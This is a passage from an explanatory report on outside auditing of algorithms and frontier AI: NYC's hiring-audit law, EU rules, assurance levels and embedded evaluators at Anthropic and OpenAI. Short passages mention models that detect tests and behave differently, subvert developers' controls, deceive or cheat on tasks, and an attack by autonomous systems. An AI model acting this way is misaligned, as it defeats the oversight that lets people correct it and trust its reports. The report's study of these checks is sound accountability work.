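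Zero-knowledge proofs go further, using cryptography to let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. The maker of the hiring program from the first section could publish a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of its model. An auditor could then ask whether that model meets the four-fifths rule on an agreed set of applications. The company would run the calculation and issue a proof that anyone could check, and nobody outside would see the model or the applications. Such proofs currently take too much computing power for routine use on large systems. They also cover only the properties someone thought to ask about. Because the Northeastern team could explore the data freely, it found that Black players had more gaps in their data, which a proof that the model met the four-fifths rule would not have revealed.

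Even generous access leaves the auditor dependent on what the company chooses to show. Raji and colleagues cite a study of inspections by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which missed major violations partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews. Another study, of 205 English hospitals, found that patients thought the wards were cleaner during inspections. Unannounced visits are one way to reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", a record of how a company used its computing power, which could expose a model trained in secret. They would have the auditor assume the worst if a company withholds something without a good reason.

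More access does not guarantee better findings, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues about the leading companies' recent promises to let outside evaluators see their operations. An auditor with a model's weights and a poor test may learn less than one with an ordinary user account and a good test. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

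### Protecting auditors who have no contract

An auditor with no contract doesn't depend on the company's goodwill but risks retaliation. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivers advertisements. The German group AlgorithmWatch faced legal threats over its research on Instagram, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society watchdogs. Raji and colleagues, who collected these cases, note that companies can also block auditors with paywalls and restrictive terms of service.

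A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that people who test a system in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow published rules, report flaws responsibly and do not misuse any private information. A company could offer such a promise without waiting for legislation.

Contracts cannot replace this kind of protection, because some tests only work if the company does not know about them. Suppose an auditor wants to test whether a company notices when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Using a special account approved by the company would reveal the test, so the auditor has to use ordinary accounts and break the terms of use.

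*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes combining safe harbours with a system for reporting flaws, borrowed largely from computer security. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow common rules of engagement, so that a company could reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a shared infrastructure would pass each report on to everyone affected. This infrastructure addresses a problem that a speaker raises in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. If a flaw lies in a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whom the finder should tell.

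The main objection to safe harbours is that they might shelter people who misuse a system and call it research. Attaching conditions to the protection reduces that danger, but if a court decides only afterwards whether a tester met them, a cautious researcher without a lawyer may still stay away. Brundage and colleagues also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have caught. Safe harbours also give testers no additional access, so they don't help with questions that testers cannot answer by querying the system.

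People who are not researchers can contribute reports too. Raji and colleagues propose a national system where anyone could complain about an algorithm and regulators could use the complaints to decide what to audit. In nursing homes, complaints have predicted how well a home did at its next inspection. But people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain to their city about street conditions, so a system that relies only on complaints may direct auditors away from the people with the most to report.

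### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They do not measure safety, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Length and estimated cost | A possible conclusion | What could still escape notice |
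|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems |
| 2, moderate | some of the models' internals, records of decisions, interviews across departments | months; $1 million or more | the company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release rules | problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment |
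| 3, high | all models and any document or decision, with continuous monitoring | several years; several million dollars a year | no secret training run above an agreed size | deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | as at level 3, plus inspections at short notice and checks on the chips | continuous; several million dollars a year | the company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

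At the first level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what it cannot test. At the second, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. The third level is meant to catch most concealment. The fourth borrows from how arms control treaties are verified, and Brundage and colleagues think the US and China might one day need it to check each other's promises about AI. The independence requirements also get stricter, and from the third level up, someone other than the company being audited must pay for the audit.

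Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote in January 2026, a few audits had reached the first level. They thought the second level would be feasible by mid-2026 and the third perhaps by early 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily.

The scheme is clearly better than the single word "audited" because it requires auditors to state what they could have missed. Its weakness is that each level combines access, time, methods and independence, which do not always go together. An evaluator might have access typical of the third level while the company pays the evaluator and edits the report. A single number would then hide either the good access or the lack of independence, and the company would have a strong incentive to advertise the higher number. Several of the paper's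 authors also work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would benefit from greater demand for them, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

### Trying out a full procedure

The most complete attempt to turn such ideas into a working procedure is a framework that Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. They call it assurance instead of audit because they want assessors to work with a company throughout a system's life and help it improve, whereas they associate audits with punishment after the fact. It has four parts:

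- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to its monitoring in use
- interview questions for each group, including end users and affected communities as well as managers and developers
- a rubric that compares both the development process and its results with good practice
- a template for the final report, with recommendations

The team tried the framework on a tool that labels business documents for a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six people with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The framework revealed problems specific to each system and could be used in two very different organisations. The team also learned that assessors need room to adapt the procedure and that the timing of an assessment matters.

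Kim and colleagues stress that this evidence is early. The people who designed the framework also carried out both trials, and the six experts judged how useful it looked without having used it on a real system. The trials do not show whether the framework finds more than a capable auditor would find without it. Kim and colleagues also define "third-party" loosely, as anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include other employees of the same organization. Still, few other proposals give a role in the procedure to the people affected by a system, who in the housing case would be people in need of a home. Their role is modest, because answering an assessor's questions is only consultation.

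*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) offers another approach to a common audit procedure, a list of 43 requirements drawn from 74 earlier publications. The list covers audits of robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. When 128 practitioners rated the requirements, about 81% of the ratings were favourable. The practitioners also added a requirement about components from other companies, which an auditor may have no right to inspect. Nobody has yet tested the list in a real audit, and such broad approval does little to help an auditor decide what to leave out when time runs short.

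An audit can follow a sound procedure and still serve the wrong purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

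### Where the proposals conflict

Deep access takes time, and auditors grow familiar with a company as they work. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to stay with a company for several years at the third level of assurance. Yet Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Replacing auditors regularly would reduce that risk but lose what they had learned about a complicated company. Research on rotation in financial auditing is mixed. One study found few benefits overall, though companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed. The fourth level of assurance would avoid the choice between keeping and replacing auditors by using several independent teams, but few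 auditees would accept that burden voluntarily.

Clear standards also conflict with open-ended inquiry. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to ask whether, for example, an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, rather than "Is there bias?" A court or regulator can use the answer to a precise question. Brundage and colleagues worry more that narrow questions let a company technically keep its promises while serious risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they learn. The pymetrics audit illustrates both points, since it produced a firm verdict but excluded some questions. An auditor could apply a fixed set of tests and then follow its own leads, but the results of the second part would be hard to compare between companies.

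A third disagreement is over the purpose of outside assessments. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes some of them as a source of specialist skill or extra staff in busy periods, and less as a check on a company's claims. Kim and colleagues also want a constructive relationship. Companies will admit helpers more readily than inspectors, and may tell them more. But an assessor who has helped repair a system is partly judging their own work, which is why financial auditors may not help prepare the accounts they audit.

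Background checks, confidentiality agreements and demands for deep technical expertise make companies willing to allow audits, but they also favour a small circle of specialists. Raji and colleagues want accreditation to reach public interest groups, law firms and journalists, because academics and consultants may overlook what matters to other communities. Yet a journalist could hardly sign a confidentiality agreement, and a tenants' group is unlikely to have the required expertise in AI security.

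## What happened when laws first required outside audits?

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use software to help choose people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. The city can fine violators between $500 and $1,500 a day.

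The city's detailed rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), specifies what auditors must calculate. If the software selects candidates, the auditor calculates the pass rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, and then the impact ratios. The law therefore covers the combined groups that the pymetrics audit left out. If the software scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers often set their cut-offs elsewhere. If two groups were equally likely to beat the median but one rarely reached the top tenth, an employer that interviewed only the top tenth could still publish a perfect ratio.

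The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The city relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to look for fairer software.

To count as independent, an auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the software. During the audit, it may not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a significant financial interest in either. The rule does not mention jobs the auditor holds with them before or after the audit. It also lets the employer choose and pay the auditor, and requires no accreditation.

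### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each, so the law applies. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each, so it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other conclusions.

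Outsiders can't see these weights, so in practice each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on interviews with auditors and other experts (17 people, according to its summary). One interviewee pointed out that an employer can always say "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". Another blamed the narrow scope on heavy lobbying by large employment companies.

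Lobbying also moved the duty to arrange an audit from the vendors, who build the software, to the employers who use it, which made the audits harder. The calculations were simple, but employers often had no record of applicants' sex or race, so the auditor had to get data from a vendor that had no obligation to provide it. One client had no figures for men and women, so it assumed an even split throughout. Other clients told auditors that they could not be biased because they did not collect such data.

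### How many employers complied?

Groves found published audits from only around 20 of the city's roughly 200,000 employers. The comparison proves little, because nobody knows how many of the 200,000 use software that the law covers.

Wright and colleagues counted audits and notices more systematically. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They covered 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships.

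| | Employers | Published audits | Published notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notices that employers emailed to applicants. The sample also provides little information about jobs that don't usually go to graduates. Still, only 11 employers had published both documents.

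Wright and colleagues do not call the other employers non-compliant, because an outsider can't tell why an employer has published no audit. The employer may not use the software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance". When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

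Employers had a good reason not to publish their results, because a ratio below 0.8 can attract a federal investigation or a lawsuit, and publishing it gives the other side evidence. "Everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight," a person with experience at a vendor told Groves. The largest fine for one continuous violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a discrimination case, so an employer that followed the law could end up worse off than one that ignored it. Several auditors said they had completed audits that their clients then chose not to publish.

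### What the published audits showed

The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because Wright's team counted individual ratios, while Gerchick's counted audits with at least one low ratio. If every audit contained twenty ratios and one of them was low, 5% of the ratios would be low, but 100% of the audits would have a low ratio. Gerchick's team also had a larger and later sample.

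Employers with bad results were probably less likely to publish them, so neither figure gives the rate of bias in New York's hiring software. Auditors told Groves's research team that many, if not most, tools on the market break the four-fifths rule.

Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if *s* of the *a* applicants known to belong to a group passed, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true pass rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). Suppose 45 of 100 women passed, half of the men passed, and 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio would be 0.9. If all 50 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would drop to 0.6.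 If all 50 were women who passed, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

Under the extreme assumption that the missing applicants all belong to a single group, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues concede that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about ratios that employers publish to two decimal places.

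Some audits used little or no data from real applicants. The rule lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant result, but it doesn't specify how to produce that data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't show whether the tool itself was fair.

The rule also lets several employers pool their data if they use the same tool. The audits that JetBlue, Pfizer and others posted for HireVue's screening tools seemed to contain some of the same results. Readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooled figures can also hide large gaps in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics.

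### An auditor's opinion on a company's own test

HackerRank sells online coding tests to employers. In July 2024, the auditing company BABL AI issued an opinion on a HackerRank product that flags candidates who may have had help from someone else. HackerRank (2024) has posted the opinion and the results on its help pages.

HackerRank tested the product itself in May 2023. BABL AI did no testing of its own, but read the company's documents, interviewed its staff, watched parts of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. It then stated that HackerRank's testing and results met its criteria "in all material respects". Similarly, a financial auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts a company has prepared are reliable. BABL AI describes its method as a cooperative third-party audit. The term fits, although the Northeastern team that audited pymetrics did much more of the testing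 itself.

The product met every criterion, including several about governance and risk assessment that go beyond the city's rule. BABL AI stated that it was not certifying the product as free of bias and that it took no position on whether the law covered the product.

Nobody had asked the candidates for their sex or race, so HackerRank used software that guessed both from their names. Groves says the law prohibits this practice. BABL AI thought the guessed labels probably made the results "test data", and left the matter to the city. It also warned readers to interpret the results with this in mind, but did not change its verdict.

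The choice of what to count as success mattered even more. HackerRank counted a candidate as successful if the product did not flag them for suspected cheating. By that measure, 86.0% of Hispanic candidates and 76.2% of Black candidates succeeded, a ratio of 0.89, which easily meets the four-fifths rule. But the product flagged 14.0% of Hispanic candidates and 23.8% of Black candidates, so Black candidates were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. Counting the favourable outcome is the usual way to apply the rule, so BABL AI's acceptance of it is defensible, though a candidate who was wrongly flagged would probably find the comparison of flag rates more relevant.

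The posted table also contains errors. It gives identical figures for Black men and Black women, 807 candidates each, but only 1,070 Black candidates in total. It lists 1,621 Asian men and women combined, but only 1,184 Asian candidates overall. These may be mistakes made in copying the audit to the web, and none of the posted ratios is below 0.8. But simple addition reveals the errors, and they were on the page when HackerRank last updated it in December 2024.

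Other auditors have been less careful with their conclusions. Gerchick and colleagues describe one that said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. That doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, since a client whose tool failed might have kept the audit private.

### Enforcement, and what has changed since

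The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

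The complaints system hardly worked either. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that employers were obeying the law.

DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train its staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could show how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which published tables of ratios cannot show.

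The agency also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and took office in 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the agency now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the agency contacts them, which is some evidence that employers' lawyers now take the agency seriously. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025.

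Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. The impact ratio matters legally because of the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful if it shuts out one group without measuring what the job requires, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes that the Trump administration is attacking this protection but that it remains part of the Civil Rights Act. If federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact cases, employers may feel safer publishing low ratios but will also have less reason to improve them.

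Groves's interviewees liked having one standard calculation, and auditors reported that some companies had adopted better data practices because of the law. One interviewee saw the law as a flawed but necessary first attempt. A later version could fix many of its faults with fairly modest changes. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the agency before using a tool, and that the agency keep all the audits in one public place. This would end much of the uncertainty over null compliance, as long as the law also stopped letting employers decide whether it applies to them.

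### What job applicants got

The law was meant to help applicants, but it gave them almost no part in the audits. Auditors do not have to speak to them, and BABL AI's account of its procedures mentions interviews with HackerRank's employees but none with candidates. One of Groves's interviewees, whose company prepares employers for audits, did not think it was the company's job to serve candidates as well as clients. Civil society groups had more influence earlier, when they campaigned for this kind of regulation and could comment on the draft rules. Once the law was in force, they had to search for the audit results themselves. *Auditing the Audits* drew on hundreds of hours of searching by a team of six, two of whom, including Gerchick, worked for the American Civil Liberties Union.

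Applicants were supposed to use the audits to decide whether to apply. The Cornell students, who were trained and knew what to look for, clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages and often found no audit. Most of the audits they did find were tables of ratios with little explanation. An applicant who understood the table and disliked the results could ask to be assessed another way, but the employer could refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, required it. The audits do not have to cover disability or age, and applicants cannot sue under the law if an employer ignores it.

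New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect the city's own employees. The study must include any feedback from employees about the tools they use at work. It also covers hiring, but the law does not require feedback from applicants, including those the software rejected.

### The European Union's two approaches

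Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list. These companies, unlike the employers, therefore do not decide for themselves whether they are covered. Article 37 requires each one to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditor access to its data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions.

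The rules on independence are also stricter than New York's. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or take a fee that depends on the result. But platforms still choose their own auditors, and have mostly hired large accounting firms.

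The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. New York's law has no equivalent, but its auditors know what to calculate. The platforms' duties under the Act include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, and Groves notes that researchers have found it unclear when a risk becomes systemic. Without a clear standard, an auditor may check only that the platform has a procedure for assessing risks, not whether the procedure finds the right ones.

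Article 37 gives platform users and civil society groups no formal role in the audit, although some proposals would give civil society one. They can read the report once the platform publishes it, which may be three months after the auditor delivers it, and the platform may remove confidential passages first.

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk systems, the ones that it regards as most likely to harm people's safety or rights. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, in a procedure called conformity assessment. Article 43 sets out who carries it out:

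- For software in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, the body that approves the product also checks the AI.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider needs an outside body unless it has fully applied official European standards or common specifications.
- For the other high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring, education and access to public benefits, the provider assesses the system itself.

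The maker of the imaginary hiring program could therefore sell it across the EU without an outside audit under the AI Act, while an employer in New York might need one every year. The European assessment would cover more, including training data quality, documentation and human oversight. But the company would be judging its own work, and it would not have to ask applicants what they thought. These duties were originally due to apply to hiring software from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

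## How do outside auditors work inside frontier AI companies?

The law required the employers and platforms in the last section to arrange audits. Frontier developers have mostly admitted auditors by choice, and until autumn 2026 this was usually for short tests before a model's release. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun admitting embedded assessors, who work on the company's premises and can study unreleased models.

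### Tests before a release

OpenAI described its earlier terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It gave outside groups early versions of its models. Testers studying biological or cyber risks also got versions without the usual safeguards. Several groups could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI offered to pay every tester regardless of the results, and some declined.

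Contract excerpts that OpenAI published show that testers signed non-disclosure agreements and could publish only what OpenAI had approved in writing. The contract itself and the output of unreleased models were confidential. If a tester had found a dangerous ability in a model that OpenAI then decided to use only internally, the tester would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published their own reports.

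Some outsiders reviewed a company's testing methods instead of testing its models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to criticise its design. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others.

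Not all of this work counts as auditing. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models and took part in many of these exercises, once clarified that it had "not intended to claim to have audited anything" (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). A test that only measures what a model can do is closer to a benchmark. METR's later reviews of companies' risk reports fit the definition of an audit better, because METR checks a specific claim a company has made about its own safety.

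### Why evaluators wanted to come inside

In 2026, details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gave three general reasons for placing evaluators inside AI companies. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, before release. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Third, a model may detect a test and behave differently.

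Working inside a company might not solve the last of these problems. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. An assessor with an employee's account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

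On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow development of more capable models. He proposed embedded evaluators to verify any slowdown, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Both companies have signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with outside evaluators.

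### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

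METR published two documents about Anthropic on November 5. One assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to the news agency AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In the other, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

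METR could therefore contradict its host in public, but readers cannot check most of its reasoning. For this work, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more serious, because other experts might have read the evidence differently.

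### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
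- METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

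Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but it is hard to call it an audit if its main aim is to help OpenAI rather than hold the company to account.

The table compares OpenAI's older terms with those of two embedded arrangements. Transluce published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

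| | Testers before a release, OpenAI (2025) | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | outside groups under non-disclosure agreements | six METR staff | staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What they see | early versions of a model; sometimes its reasoning, or a version without safeguards | internal tools and information, with employee-like access | a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
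| Who pays | OpenAI offers payment | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who decides what to publish | OpenAI must approve the text | METR | Transluce, within the limits below |
| What the company can hold back | confidential information, including the output of unreleased models | non-public information | intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

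Transluce can study OpenAI's internal-only models but may publish results only about released ones. This restriction weakens one of the main arguments for embedding auditors, that serious risks can arise before a release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can complain to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

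OpenAI may also delay publication. It had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Pymetrics had a similar right, limited to 30 days.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer said that OpenAI had skipped a safety test. If OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on a pre-approved list.

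Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In interviews, she said, employees "tell you what you're missing." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, made the same point to Krywko, arguing that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets no further than one with nothing.

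OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz considers the pilots valuable, especially because OpenAI started them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that they don't, describing its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

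### Testing by governments

Government institutes also test models before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private groups, and had given its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. In 2026 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, with an emphasis on national security.

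A government tester doesn't need the company's money and may have access to classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a nonprofit doesn't. But it depends on politicians. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and gave it new priorities, and one of its directors, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days.

Some companies admit far fewer outsiders than others. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a varied group of outside testers, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades overall. METR has tested several of DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement. It could do so because anyone can download them, but the tests did not show how the company works.

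### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

The most systematic evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports about frontier models from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of these as bad news about a particular model or developer that could amount to a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, then looked for evidence that anyone had responded.

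The study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but took binding action in only one case.

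The 86% figure may overstate how many problems companies ignored, because it includes any they fixed without saying so. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, only 43% of the significant findings would have gone unaddressed, but the study would still have reported 86%. Companies may have reasons to keep quiet about a fix, since announcing it draws attention to the fault. On the other hand, the sample contains only published findings, and a company that must approve a tester's report can keep an embarrassing result out of the sample. The study is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a warning had any effect, but much weaker evidence about how often warnings did. It also covers only the period before the embedded arrangements began.

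Some outside work has clearly led to changes. Outsiders with deep access found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company changed its practice. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported part of its February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside work also led to changes in the gpt-oss experiment. Corrections to a report or an experiment might not count as remedies under the Belfer Center's definition, but they can affect a decision to release a model. An assessment can also have an effect by reaching the public. NPR reported that METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research prompted concern in the field while some people were calling for new regulation.

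### Depending on the company

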